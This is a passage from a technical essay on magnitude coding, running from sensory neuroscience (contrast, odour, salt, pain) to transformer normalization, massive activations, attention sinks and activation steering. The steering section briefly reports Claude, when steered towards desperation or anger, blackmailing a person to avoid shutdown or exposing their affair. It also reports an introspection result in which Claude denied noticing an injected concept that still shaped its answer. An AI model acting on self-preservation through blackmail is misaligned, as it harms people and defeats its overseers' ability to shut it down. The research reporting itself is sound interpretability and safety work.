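The first factor, γ, depends only on the difference between the edge's angle φ and the preferred angle θ, and the second depends only on the contrast c. With n = 2 and σ = 20%, raising the contrast from 10% to 80% increases the second factor from 0.2 to 0.94, which makes every response 4.7 times as large, whatever the angle.

The rule is not exact for every cell. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* cites measurements from ferrets in which tuning width was nearly constant for most cells, but not all. *Orientation Tuning in V1 Is Contrast Invariant on Short, but not Long, Timescales* (Ghodrati, Zavitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that tuning width in marmosets did not depend on contrast when each contrast level was held for 30 minutes. A linear decoder still identified the angle more accurately at high contrast,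 so a constant pattern can be harder to recognise when it is weak.

Later work also challenged the idea that all neurons share one normalization pool. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* fitted a model to the responses of macaque V1 neurons to natural images and found that the pool depended on orientation. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the spatial scale, tuning and timing of normalization differ between layers of V1. In *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023) found that the strength of normalization varied from neuron to neuron.

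Neurons with different pools don't necessarily preserve the pattern. If the inputs are again (3, 1), but the first neuron's pool contains both neurons and the second neuron's pool contains only itself, the responses are 3/5 = 0.6 and 1/2 = 0.5. At ten times the intensity, they are 30/41 = 0.73 and 10/11 = 0.91, so the second neuron now responds more strongly than the first. The formula for orientation and contrast is therefore a good approximation only when neurons have sufficiently similar pools.

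### Odours that change character when they get stronger

Some substances smell different at different concentrations. Indole, which contributes to the scent of jasmine, can smell floral when dilute and faecal when concentrated. The most likely explanation is that high concentrations also activate less sensitive receptors, which changes the combination of active neurons. Strong odours can also stimulate the trigeminal nerve, which adds a stinging or burning sensation.

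Descriptions of smells can't rule out the possibility that the same neurons stand for something else when they fire faster. Fruit flies provide a better test. They are less attracted to strong vinegar than to dilute vinegar, and strong vinegar activates an additional glomerulus. When researchers silenced the input to that glomerulus, strong vinegar became attractive again. When they artificially activated that input in the presence of dilute vinegar, the flies became less attracted to the vinegar. In this case, the behaviour changed because an additional channel became active, not because the original channels changed their meaning.

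### Salt that attracts and repels

Many animals seek out weakly salty food and avoid very salty food. *Salt Sensation and Regulation* puts the usual turning point at about 100 millimoles per litre, roughly a fifth of the concentration in seawater. A single salt-sensitive neuron could in principle produce both reactions if the magnitude of its response encoded identity, with the brain treating slow firing as "eat" and fast firing as "stop".

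Animals detect low and high concentrations of salt with different cells. In rodents, one pathway depends on sodium channels that the drug amiloride blocks. It responds at 10 to 150 millimoles per litre and makes salt attractive, as *Sensing Senses* explains. A second pathway, which amiloride doesn't block, responds only to higher concentrations and makes salt aversive. The cells and molecules behind this second pathway have been harder to identify, and *The Role of the Anion in Salt (NaCl) Detection* (Menon and Chen, 2019) describes them as incompletely understood. The amiloride-sensitive pathway plays only a minor role in human taste, so the rodent explanation may not apply directly to people.

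*Salt an Essential Nutrient* reports that the thresholds of low-salt and high-salt taste neurons in flies are about ten times apart. *A complex peripheral code for salt taste in Drosophila* (Jaeger, Stanley and colleagues, 2018) mapped the taste neurons on the outer mouthparts and found that salt activated four of the five classes. Two responded like low-salt cells and two like high-salt cells. Attraction to low salt depended mainly on the neurons that also detect sugar. Avoidance of high salt depended on the neurons that detect bitter substances and on another group that releases the neurotransmitter glutamate.

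With two channels, an animal can go from liking salt to avoiding it even though more activity in one channel always means more attraction and more activity in the other always means more aversion. Suppose the attractive channel's response levels off at 5, while the aversive channel starts responding at a higher concentration and climbs to 10. If the animal acts on the attractive response minus the aversive one, its preference goes from +5 to −5 as the salt gets stronger.

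An animal's response to salt also depends on what it needs. *Sodium Intake and Disease* reports that animals short of sodium strongly prefer solutions of 300 to 500 millimoles per litre, which they normally avoid. In Jaeger and colleagues' flies, the influence of the glutamate-releasing neurons depended on how much salt the flies had eaten before. The same concentration can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, so concentration alone doesn't determine what the taste means to the animal.

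### Is pain just strong stimulation?

The closest biological counterpart to bands on a single line is the intensity theory of pain, which had prominent supporters in the nineteenth century. According to this theory, pain has no nerves of its own, and the nerves for touch or warmth produce it when they respond strongly enough. In the rival specificity theory, pain has separate nerves.

Evidence from the skin favours specificity. The skin has many nerve fibres, called nociceptors, that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals but hardly at all to gentle touch. When researchers stimulated single touch fibres in awake volunteers through fine electrodes, faster stimulation changed the sensation of touch or vibration but did not make it painful. People with rare mutations that disable a sodium channel called Nav1.7 feel no pain but can still feel touch. So when a gentle press becomes painful,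 the main change at the skin is that additional fibres become active.

The intensity theory has more support in the spinal cord. Some neurons there, called wide-dynamic-range neurons, receive signals from both touch fibres and nociceptors. They fire moderately when something strokes the skin and faster when something pinches it, so their firing rate alone could separate touch from pain. But other spinal neurons respond almost exclusively to harmful stimuli, and the brain could use these instead. To settle the question, researchers would need to change only the firing rate of the wide-dynamic-range neurons and see whether the sensation turned from touch into pain at some threshold.

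After an injury, a light touch can hurt. Touch fibres can contribute to this pain without firing faster than before, because the spinal circuits that receive their signals have changed.

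## What normalization layers leave of magnitude

Like many sensory circuits, transformers divide their activations by a measure of overall size. Their equivalent of the constant σ, usually written ε, is so small that it only prevents division by zero. As a result, the next block receives almost no information about how long a vector was. But normalization preserves its proportions, and the residual stream keeps the vector's original length.

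### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common methods. For an activation vector x with n entries, LayerNorm first computes the mean μ and the standard deviation of the entries:

LayerNorm(x)_i = g_i (x_i − μ) / sd + b_i, with sd = √(((x_1 − μ)² + … + (x_n − μ)²)/n)

The gains g_i and biases b_i are learned numbers that stay the same for every input. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, left out the mean and divided by the root mean square (RMS) alone:

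RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i x_i / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_n²)/n) = ‖x‖/√n

RMSNorm was faster than LayerNorm and gave translations of about the same quality, which suggests that rescaling matters more than subtracting the mean. GPT-2, Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm, while Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm.

The table shows both methods with gains of 1 and biases of 0. The second vector is twice the first, and the third is the first with 10 added to every entry.

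| Vector | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 6) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| (2, 4, 12) | (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |
| (11, 12, 16) | (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) | (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39) |

Doubling a vector doubles its RMS and standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels when a normalization layer divides by either one, as any positive factor would. A negative factor reverses the signs of the rescaled entries, so normalization still distinguishes a vector from its negative.

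RMSNorm rescales every vector to lie on a sphere of radius √n, then multiplies each coordinate by its gain. LayerNorm does the same after removing the component along (1, 1, …, 1), as *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) describes.

### A coefficient next to a fixed reference

Suppose the activations for a recipe, a sarcastic review and a legal contract are 2d, 4d and 8d, where d is the same vector in each case. Normalization turns all three into the same vector, so the next block processes them identically.

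Real activations have other components. Let s be the coefficient along d, and suppose the vector also has a perpendicular component of length c that is the same on every input. If we scale the result to norm 1 instead of √n, the coefficient along d becomes

s / √(s² + c²)

| s/c | Coefficient after normalization | Reference after normalization | Angle from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.894 | 26.6° |
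| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 45.0° |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 63.4° |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 84.3° |

Increasing s from 0.5 to 1 raises the normalized coefficient by 0.26, but increasing s from 2 to 10 adds only 0.10. The normalized coefficient stays below 1 however large s becomes. Normalization bends the line into an arc, which is a quarter circle for positive coefficients and a half circle if negative ones are included.

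Crowding makes levels harder to distinguish when errors arise after normalization, for example through rounding, or when the reference c varies. It does not worsen the effect of noise already in s, because that noise shrinks along with the gaps between levels. If c varies by 10%, the ratio s/c varies by about 10% too. Levels of 2, 4 and 8 would still be easy to distinguish, but levels of 20 and 21 would not. Levels separated by a constant factor are therefore easier to distinguish after normalization than evenly spaced ones.

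The reference also preserves thresholds exactly. To test whether s is above 3 when c = 1, a readout can compute s − 3c. Normalization turns this into (s − 3c)/√(s² + c²), which has the same sign. A second readout can compute 5c − s. Both are positive only when s is between 3 and 5, which is true only of the reviews. The reference replaces a bias, as the constant second coordinate did in the number embeddings of Hindupur, Fel and Ba.

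In a large model, many other features share the vector, and their combined length r is usually much greater than the feature's own coefficient s. When r is 100, normalization turns coefficients of 2, 4 and 8 into about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, so the ratios between them barely change. But if r is 200 on another token, the 8 that marks a contract becomes about 0.04, the same value as the 4 that marks a review when r is 100. A reference component on the same token would shrink by the same factor, so comparing the two would still distinguish a contract from a review. Without a reference component, the coefficients can be told apart reliably only if r is fairly constant across tokens. This is more plausible because norms cluster tightly within a layer.

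### Why length still matters

Most current transformers are "pre-norm", which means that each block receives a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

Therefore, the longer h is, the less the addition changes its direction. Adding a perpendicular output of length 5 turns a vector of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 3 degrees.

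This can make an invisible length visible one block later. Take 2d, 4d and 8d again, with nothing else in the vector. The first block receives the same input in all three cases, so it adds the same vector u. If u has length 2 and is perpendicular to d, the new activations are 45, 27 and 14 degrees from d. The next normalization preserves these angles, with u now acting as the reference. A length is lost for good only at the last normalization, just before the output layer, because no later block can add anything. (Entropy neurons get around this by lengthening only a part of the vector that the output layer ignores.)

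Dilution should get stronger with depth, because the stream tends to grow. If every block added a perpendicular vector of the same length, the stream's norm would grow with the square root of the number of blocks. After 100 blocks, the stream would be ten times as long as one addition, and the next addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, growth is closer to exponential. The norm rises by about 4.5% per layer, so it is almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. In some Pythia models, however, the norm falls in the later layers.

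Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the stream also grows rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio of the length of each layer's addition to the length of the stream it was added to was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. A model could compensate for a longer stream with larger weights in its later layers, but weight decay works against this by pulling weights towards zero during training.

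Growth alone doesn't explain their result, because a smoothly growing stream should cause a gradual decline rather than a sharp drop. At the same point, the additions also switched from mostly pointing against the existing stream, which suggests erasing, to mostly reinforcing it. The later layers still affected the prediction for the current token but had little effect on later tokens, so they may serve a different purpose.

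*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that norm growth causes poor use of depth, and that this is a structural consequence of the additive stream. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two newer architectures that change the stream itself. Attention Residuals replaces the running sum with a learned, bounded combination of earlier outputs, and Hyper-Connections keeps several parallel streams. Results about activation norms in ordinary transformers may not apply to these designs.

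### Massive activations

A few tokens have far longer vectors than the rest, and almost all of the extra length lies in a handful of coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these values massive activations and loosely defined them as values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short text's hidden state qualified.

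In that model, they always occur in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then disappear. Some other models have them only on the first token, while others also have them on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

They hardly vary with the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-13B had a mean of −1,277.5 and a standard deviation of 14.6. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in one layer with zero or with their average values, and then let the model continue:

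| Edit | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and accuracy is the average over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on these values but gets almost no information from their variation, so they act like a bias rather than a measure of intensity or a set of bands. At most, they distinguish tokens that have a massive value from tokens that don't, which requires only one threshold.

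### How one block creates them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces extreme activation values through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs add these values, the residual stream carries them forward, and one or more late blocks add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. A block that receives only normalized inputs normally has difficulty cancelling a component, because those inputs don't determine whether it should subtract 2d or 8d. Here the amount to subtract is almost always the same, so a fixed response is enough.

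In LLaMA2-7B, the output of the early MLP in an affected coordinate is approximately

λ (t · x)²

where x is the normalized input, t is a trigger direction of length 1 and λ is a very large number. Doubling the match between x and t quadruples the output. Since x has a standard length, the MLP turns a particular direction into an enormous length.

The first token reliably reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention acts on it as a fixed linear function. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first.

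In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B emerge in a single layer, the seventh. They attribute these activations to the MLP and the RMSNorm before it, whose gains amplify the first token much more than the others. They report such a layer across model families, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that massive activations build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT.

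The choice of coordinates seems arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds and found that no two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates.

The size of the values depends heavily on how the model was trained. When McClendon and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a model with 51 million parameters, the peak value was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that strength, so quadrupling the weight decay would roughly halve the peak.

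### Attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head must assign attention to some tokens even when none are relevant.

Normalization connects the two phenomena. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two special coordinates. The RMS of the token's vector is about 46, so normalization turns these values into about 55 and −33, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 into 0.004. Almost everything specific to the token disappears, so the attention heads receive nearly the same input from all such tokens. A head can then learn to direct spare attention to this constant pattern.

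The timing is consistent with this explanation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations began two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

Attention sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that could absorb spare attention. The model performed as well as before and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread sinks are.

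| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block, input norm only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The sinks remained even though the activations shrank by a factor of at least seven, so extreme length is only one way to create a sink. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Once two coordinates dominate a vector, increasing them further barely changes the normalized result.

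Length also affects training, because a normalization layer scales the gradient used to update the weights by 1/RMS as it passes back, so longer activations receive smaller gradients. An attention sink accumulates gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations limit this accumulated gradient.

McClendon and colleagues tested the predicted relationship by switching off large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever one they removed. The gradient therefore seems to depend on the length of the whole vector rather than on any particular coordinate.

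### How they distort measurements of length

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the norm of the first token in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 310 times the usual level. In a 100-token text where the first token had norm 310 and the others had norm 1, the mean norm would be 4.1 and the median would be 1.

Averaging the vectors themselves causes an even bigger problem. If the 99 ordinary vectors were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have a length of about 10, compared with 310 for the first token. The average would mostly reflect the first token, which is nearly the same in every text.

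Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar the averaged activations of different layers were in 16 models. They compared each model with a theoretical network in which every layer adds an unrelated vector. Layers were more similar than in this reference network in 15 models, but seemed less similar in Gemma-3-12B, where the first token reached 11 times the usual norm. When the researchers rescaled every token to the same length before averaging, Gemma no longer stood out.

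A plot of average norm against depth can be misleading because the first token can distort the average. In LLaMA2-7B, the average would jump at layer 2 and fall near the end, even if the norms of ordinary tokens grew steadily. Researchers should therefore report the first token separately and use medians for the rest.

Ratios can also be misleading. McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median could keep rising during training even as the largest coordinate shrank, because the median shrank faster.

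### Rotating and rescaling by the same distance

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared how much damage changes in direction and length do to a model. They moved each activation the same distance δ in one of two ways. Rescaling multiplied the vector by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random. Rotation kept the length and turned the vector in a random direction by

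θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For a vector of length 20 and δ = 5, rescaling multiplies it by 1.25 or 0.75, and rotation turns it by about 14 degrees.

They applied these changes to every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M and measured the loss (the prediction error used in training) on 281 sentences. They also tested subject-verb agreement on 200 sentence pairs, checking, for example, whether the model gave "The dogs run" a higher probability than "The dogs runs". Without any changes, the loss was 4.107 and the model got 89.5% of the pairs right.

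| Distance δ | Rise in loss, rescaling | Rise in loss, rotation | Fall in agreement accuracy, rescaling | Fall in agreement accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

At the smallest distance, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. At δ = 5, rotation still raised the loss 5.4 times as much, although rescaling damaged agreement far more than rotation did.

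Normalization explains at least part of the difference in loss. A pure rescaling leaves the next block's input unchanged, whereas a rotation that moves the activation the same distance in the residual stream changes that input. Rescaling can increase the loss only by changing how far later additions turn the vector. If a block adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, it turns a vector of length 20 by 14 degrees, but by 18 degrees if rescaling has shortened the vector to 15. By the last layer, rotated activations were 3.2 times as far from their original values as rescaled ones.

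The agreement result is harder to explain. Rotation at δ = 5 multiplied perplexity by about 43 but hardly affected the choice between singular and plural verbs. Vardhan and Teja suggest that a vector's length represents its word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. But the correlation between length and depth was only 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variance. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but random changes in length would weaken length's correlation with almost anything. A better test would be to swap the lengths of two words' vectors and check whether the model then treats their grammatical positions as swapped.

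The experiments used small models, and the five random seeds changed the perturbations rather than the training. The loss result also held in Pythia-1.4B, where rotation did 56.8 times as much damage as rescaling at δ = 2, and in OPT-1.3B, where it did 32.7 times as much. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, the only model with RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is responsible. This can't be the whole explanation, because RMSNorm and LayerNorm both cancel an overall rescaling. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in other ways, and the length of its vectors could matter. If a vector is shorter than δ, the factor 1 − δ/‖h‖ is negative, so rescaling reverses the vector's direction. With δ = 2 and a length of 1.5, the factor is −0.33. The paper gives typical lengths only for Pythia-410M (15 to 25), and even there, δ =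 20 would reverse the shorter vectors. Expressing δ as a fraction of each vector's length would avoid this.

### Which magnitude codes can survive

Normalization prevents a block from distinguishing inputs that differ only in overall length. Most other kinds of magnitude coding can survive in some form.

| What carries the meaning | Effect of normalization |
|---|---|
| Length of the whole vector | The next block can't use it, but later additions can turn it into an angle |
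| Positive or negative side of a direction | Survives |
| Levels along a direction, with a steady reference | Survive, but large values crowd together |
| Levels along a direction, without a steady reference | Shift when the rest of the vector gets longer or shorter |
| Ratio between two components of the same vector | Survives |

(The entries for LayerNorm assume that the components do not lie along (1, 1, …, 1), which it removes.)

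The code in *Order by Scale* belongs in the last row, because multiplying both items' weights by the same positive number leaves the first item with the larger share.

Even the onion code could work in principle. Normalization doesn't change which token has the largest coefficient, so a block can still identify the token to remove next. Because the block writes to the original stream and each position has a fixed scale, it can subtract the right amount without access to the vector's length. A transformer would need a new layer for each token it removed, whereas a recurrent network can reuse the same weights.

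## How steering changes character as its strength grows

Researchers can also set a magnitude themselves through activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Weak steering often has no visible effect, stronger steering changes what the model writes about, and extreme steering produces nonsense. These changes could mean that a direction represents something else at high magnitudes, but there are at least three other explanations.

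### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

To steer a model, a researcher usually picks one layer and replaces each activation vector h with

h + cd

where d is the direction and c is the steering coefficient. The direction often comes from two sets of texts, one with a property and one without it, as the difference between their average activations. Many studies keep this difference at its original length instead of scaling it to 1. A strength of 2 then means twice the difference, so strengths from different studies aren't directly comparable.

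Clamping sets an SAE latent to a fixed value. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one latent's value in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. If the latent's value was f, the target is v, and d is the latent's decoder direction, the activation changes by (v − f)d. Clamping to 20 adds 20d at a token where the latent was inactive, but only 17d at a token where its value was already 3. Clamping thus removes the difference in the latent's value between the two tokens, which adding 20d to both would preserve.

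### Why the effect is not proportional to the coefficient

If an activation has norm 20 and is perpendicular to d, steering changes its norm to √(400 + c²). Its cosine with d becomes c/√(400 + c²), and the ratio of its original norm to its new norm is 20/√(400 + c²).

| Steering coefficient | New norm | Cosine with d | Original content's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.6 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
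| 60 | 63.2 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 201.0 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

(The squares of the two shares add up to 1, not the shares themselves.)

Normalization passes only these proportions to the next block. As the coefficient grows, most of the rise in cosine with the steering vector comes before most of the loss of original content. A coefficient of 5 gives a cosine of 0.24 and reduces the original content's share by only 3%. Going from 20 to 60 raises the cosine by another 0.24 but reduces the original content's share by 0.39.

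The same coefficient also affects some tokens more than others. A coefficient of 20 gives a cosine of 0.89 for an activation of norm 10, but only 0.45 for one of norm 40. In a model whose norms vary widely, such as Gemma 2, the same coefficient can be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others.

### How word probabilities respond

The output layer is a second reason that the effect of steering isn't proportional to its strength, because softmax lets one word's probability rise only if others fall. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this trade-off in a simplified model without normalization. Each word z has a number M(z), which measures how much more probable the word is in texts with the target concept than in texts without it. Steering with strength α multiplies the word's original probability by e^(αM(z)), and softmax then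 rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "She felt" and the concept is joy. Let M be 0 for "tired", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| Strength α | tired | happy | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 14% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% |

A word gains probability as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average over all words. Stronger steering raises that average until it exceeds the M of "happy", which then loses probability to "ecstatic". The probability of "happy" therefore rises and then falls, forming a band, even though each logit changes at a constant rate and the direction represents joy throughout. The combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" follows an S-shaped curve.

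In the simplified model, weak steering can change the concept's probability while adding little prediction error. The probability changes roughly in proportion to α at first, while the model's average prediction error grows with α². Doubling a small α therefore roughly doubles the change in probability but quadruples the added error.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then measured the effects of steering across a range of strengths in eleven language models, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. As strength increased, most of the words they tracked rose and then fell in probability, while a few kept rising. The share of sampled answers that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Prediction error on ordinary web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off.

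The levelling off follows from normalization. Later blocks receive inputs of a standard size, so the vectors they add stay bounded while the steering vector keeps growing. In the limit, only the steering direction remains after the final normalization, so the model predicts the same words whatever the prompt was. Once the predictions ignore the prompt, stronger steering can't make them much worse.

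Over a limited range of steering strengths, the response can still be nearly linear. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* steered Mistral-7B along a contrast between two kinds of moral reasoning and found a correlation of −0.97 between the steering coefficient and the model's stance. The same method had no effect on that test in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The study recommends that safety audits report how the response varies with steering strength, as well as its size at one strength.

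### Claude at different steering strengths

The best-known steering experiment used the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues measured clamping values in multiples of a latent's highest value on the SAE's training data. They tried many latents, with results that include the following:

| Latent | Clamped to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | −2 × maximum | Claude described itself as a person |
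| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | Claude produced an error message for correct code |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | Claude mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Addition | 5 × maximum | Claude treated a function that multiplies as one that adds |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge |

At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The strength needed for an interesting effect varied between latents, and there is no fixed strength at which steering begins to alter self-description.

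These examples are individual demonstrations, but Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the same model on standard tests. It steered 29 latents related to social bias and politics, with factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was highest between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 latents.

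Steering within this range still had unexpected effects. Moving a latent for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Steering a latent for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while steering a latent specifically about immigration changed them by 3.9%. So an effect that seems new can appear at moderate strength, without any loss of general ability.

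Lindsey (2026, first published in 2025) at Anthropic later tested whether Claude models could detect such interventions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told the models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", he took the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The strength is the number that multiplies this vector.

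When a concept was injected at low strength, Claude Opus 4.1 typically reported nothing unusual. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. In the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, it detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Sometimes the concept affected the answer even though Claude denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated its answers. Claude described a speck of dust as if it could see one, or wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", apparently losing track of what it was. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

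Correct detection was most common at intermediate strengths. This peak could arise because detection becomes more likely as the strength grows while the ability to answer the question declines, so it doesn't require a band of strengths that means "injected thought". An animal's preference for moderately salty food can arise in the same way, from two channels whose responses each change in only one direction as salt increases.

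Steering towards emotions produced a similar rise and fall. In 2026, Anthropic reported that steering Claude towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. According to The Decoder, moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the person's affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

### Changing length without changing direction

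Ordinary steering changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two on four datasets, using the seven models in which they had probed the norm and found almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity. If the norm didn't matter for steering either, a method could rotate each activation towards the concept and keep its length.

They tested this with

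y = βr(γd + √(1 − γ²) v)

where r is the original norm, v is the unit direction of the activation's component perpendicular to d, and γ is the chosen cosine with d. With β = 1, the activation keeps its norm. With β = 1.2, it becomes 20% longer but points the same way. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the gain on the steering task in percentage points.

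| Cosine γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Under the strongest steering, the extra length reduced perplexity in every comparison, by a factor of 1.8. But perplexity was still 83.5 times its usual level, so the model remained badly damaged. Steering to a cosine of 0.3 achieved most of the task gain with a much smaller rise in perplexity, and the gain had started to shrink by the time the cosine reached 0.7.

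Multiplying the whole vector by 1.2 leaves each part's share of it unchanged, so the extra length can matter only in relation to what later blocks add to the stream. With r = 20 and γ = 0.7, the original content has length 14.3 at β = 1 and 17.1 at β = 1.2. If later blocks respond to the distorted input by adding unhelpful vectors, those vectors will disturb the longer activation less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information an activation can hold, so that a strong concept leaves less room for everything else, but this can't be right if "room" means a share of the vector.

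Adding enough of d to each activation to bring its cosine with d to 0.7 leaves the original content at its full length of 20 and raises the norm to 28. At high γ, this method usually did much less damage than rotation at constant norm, which fits this account. However, when the researchers added the same amount of d to every token, restoring the original norms afterward made little difference. The benefit of extra length therefore depends on how the steering is distributed across tokens.

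### Four explanations for a change in behaviour

A sudden change at high strength could have at least four causes, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| High magnitudes have a different meaning | New, consistent content appears at a particular coefficient, and ordinary texts with that coefficient share it |
| The activation crosses a threshold in a later computation | The same content has a new effect, at a strength that depends on the prompt |
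| Steering crowds out other content | The model loses information from the prompt as the steering direction's share grows, whichever direction it is |
| The activation leaves the range seen in training | Artificial activations cause damage that natural ones with the same coefficient do not |

More than one cause can operate at once. For example, crowding out could weaken a competing signal until a later unit crosses its threshold.

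Of the four possibilities, a change in meaning has the least support. At ten times the latent's maximum, Claude's answers were still about the Golden Gate Bridge, but Claude now identified itself as the bridge. In the blackmail test, more intense anger could plausibly make the model less calculating, so its behaviour could change even if the direction still represented anger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that at a strength of 200, the most likely next words still included "laughter" for joy and "algebra" for mathematics. However, they listed only examples, and punctuation sometimes dominated the output instead.

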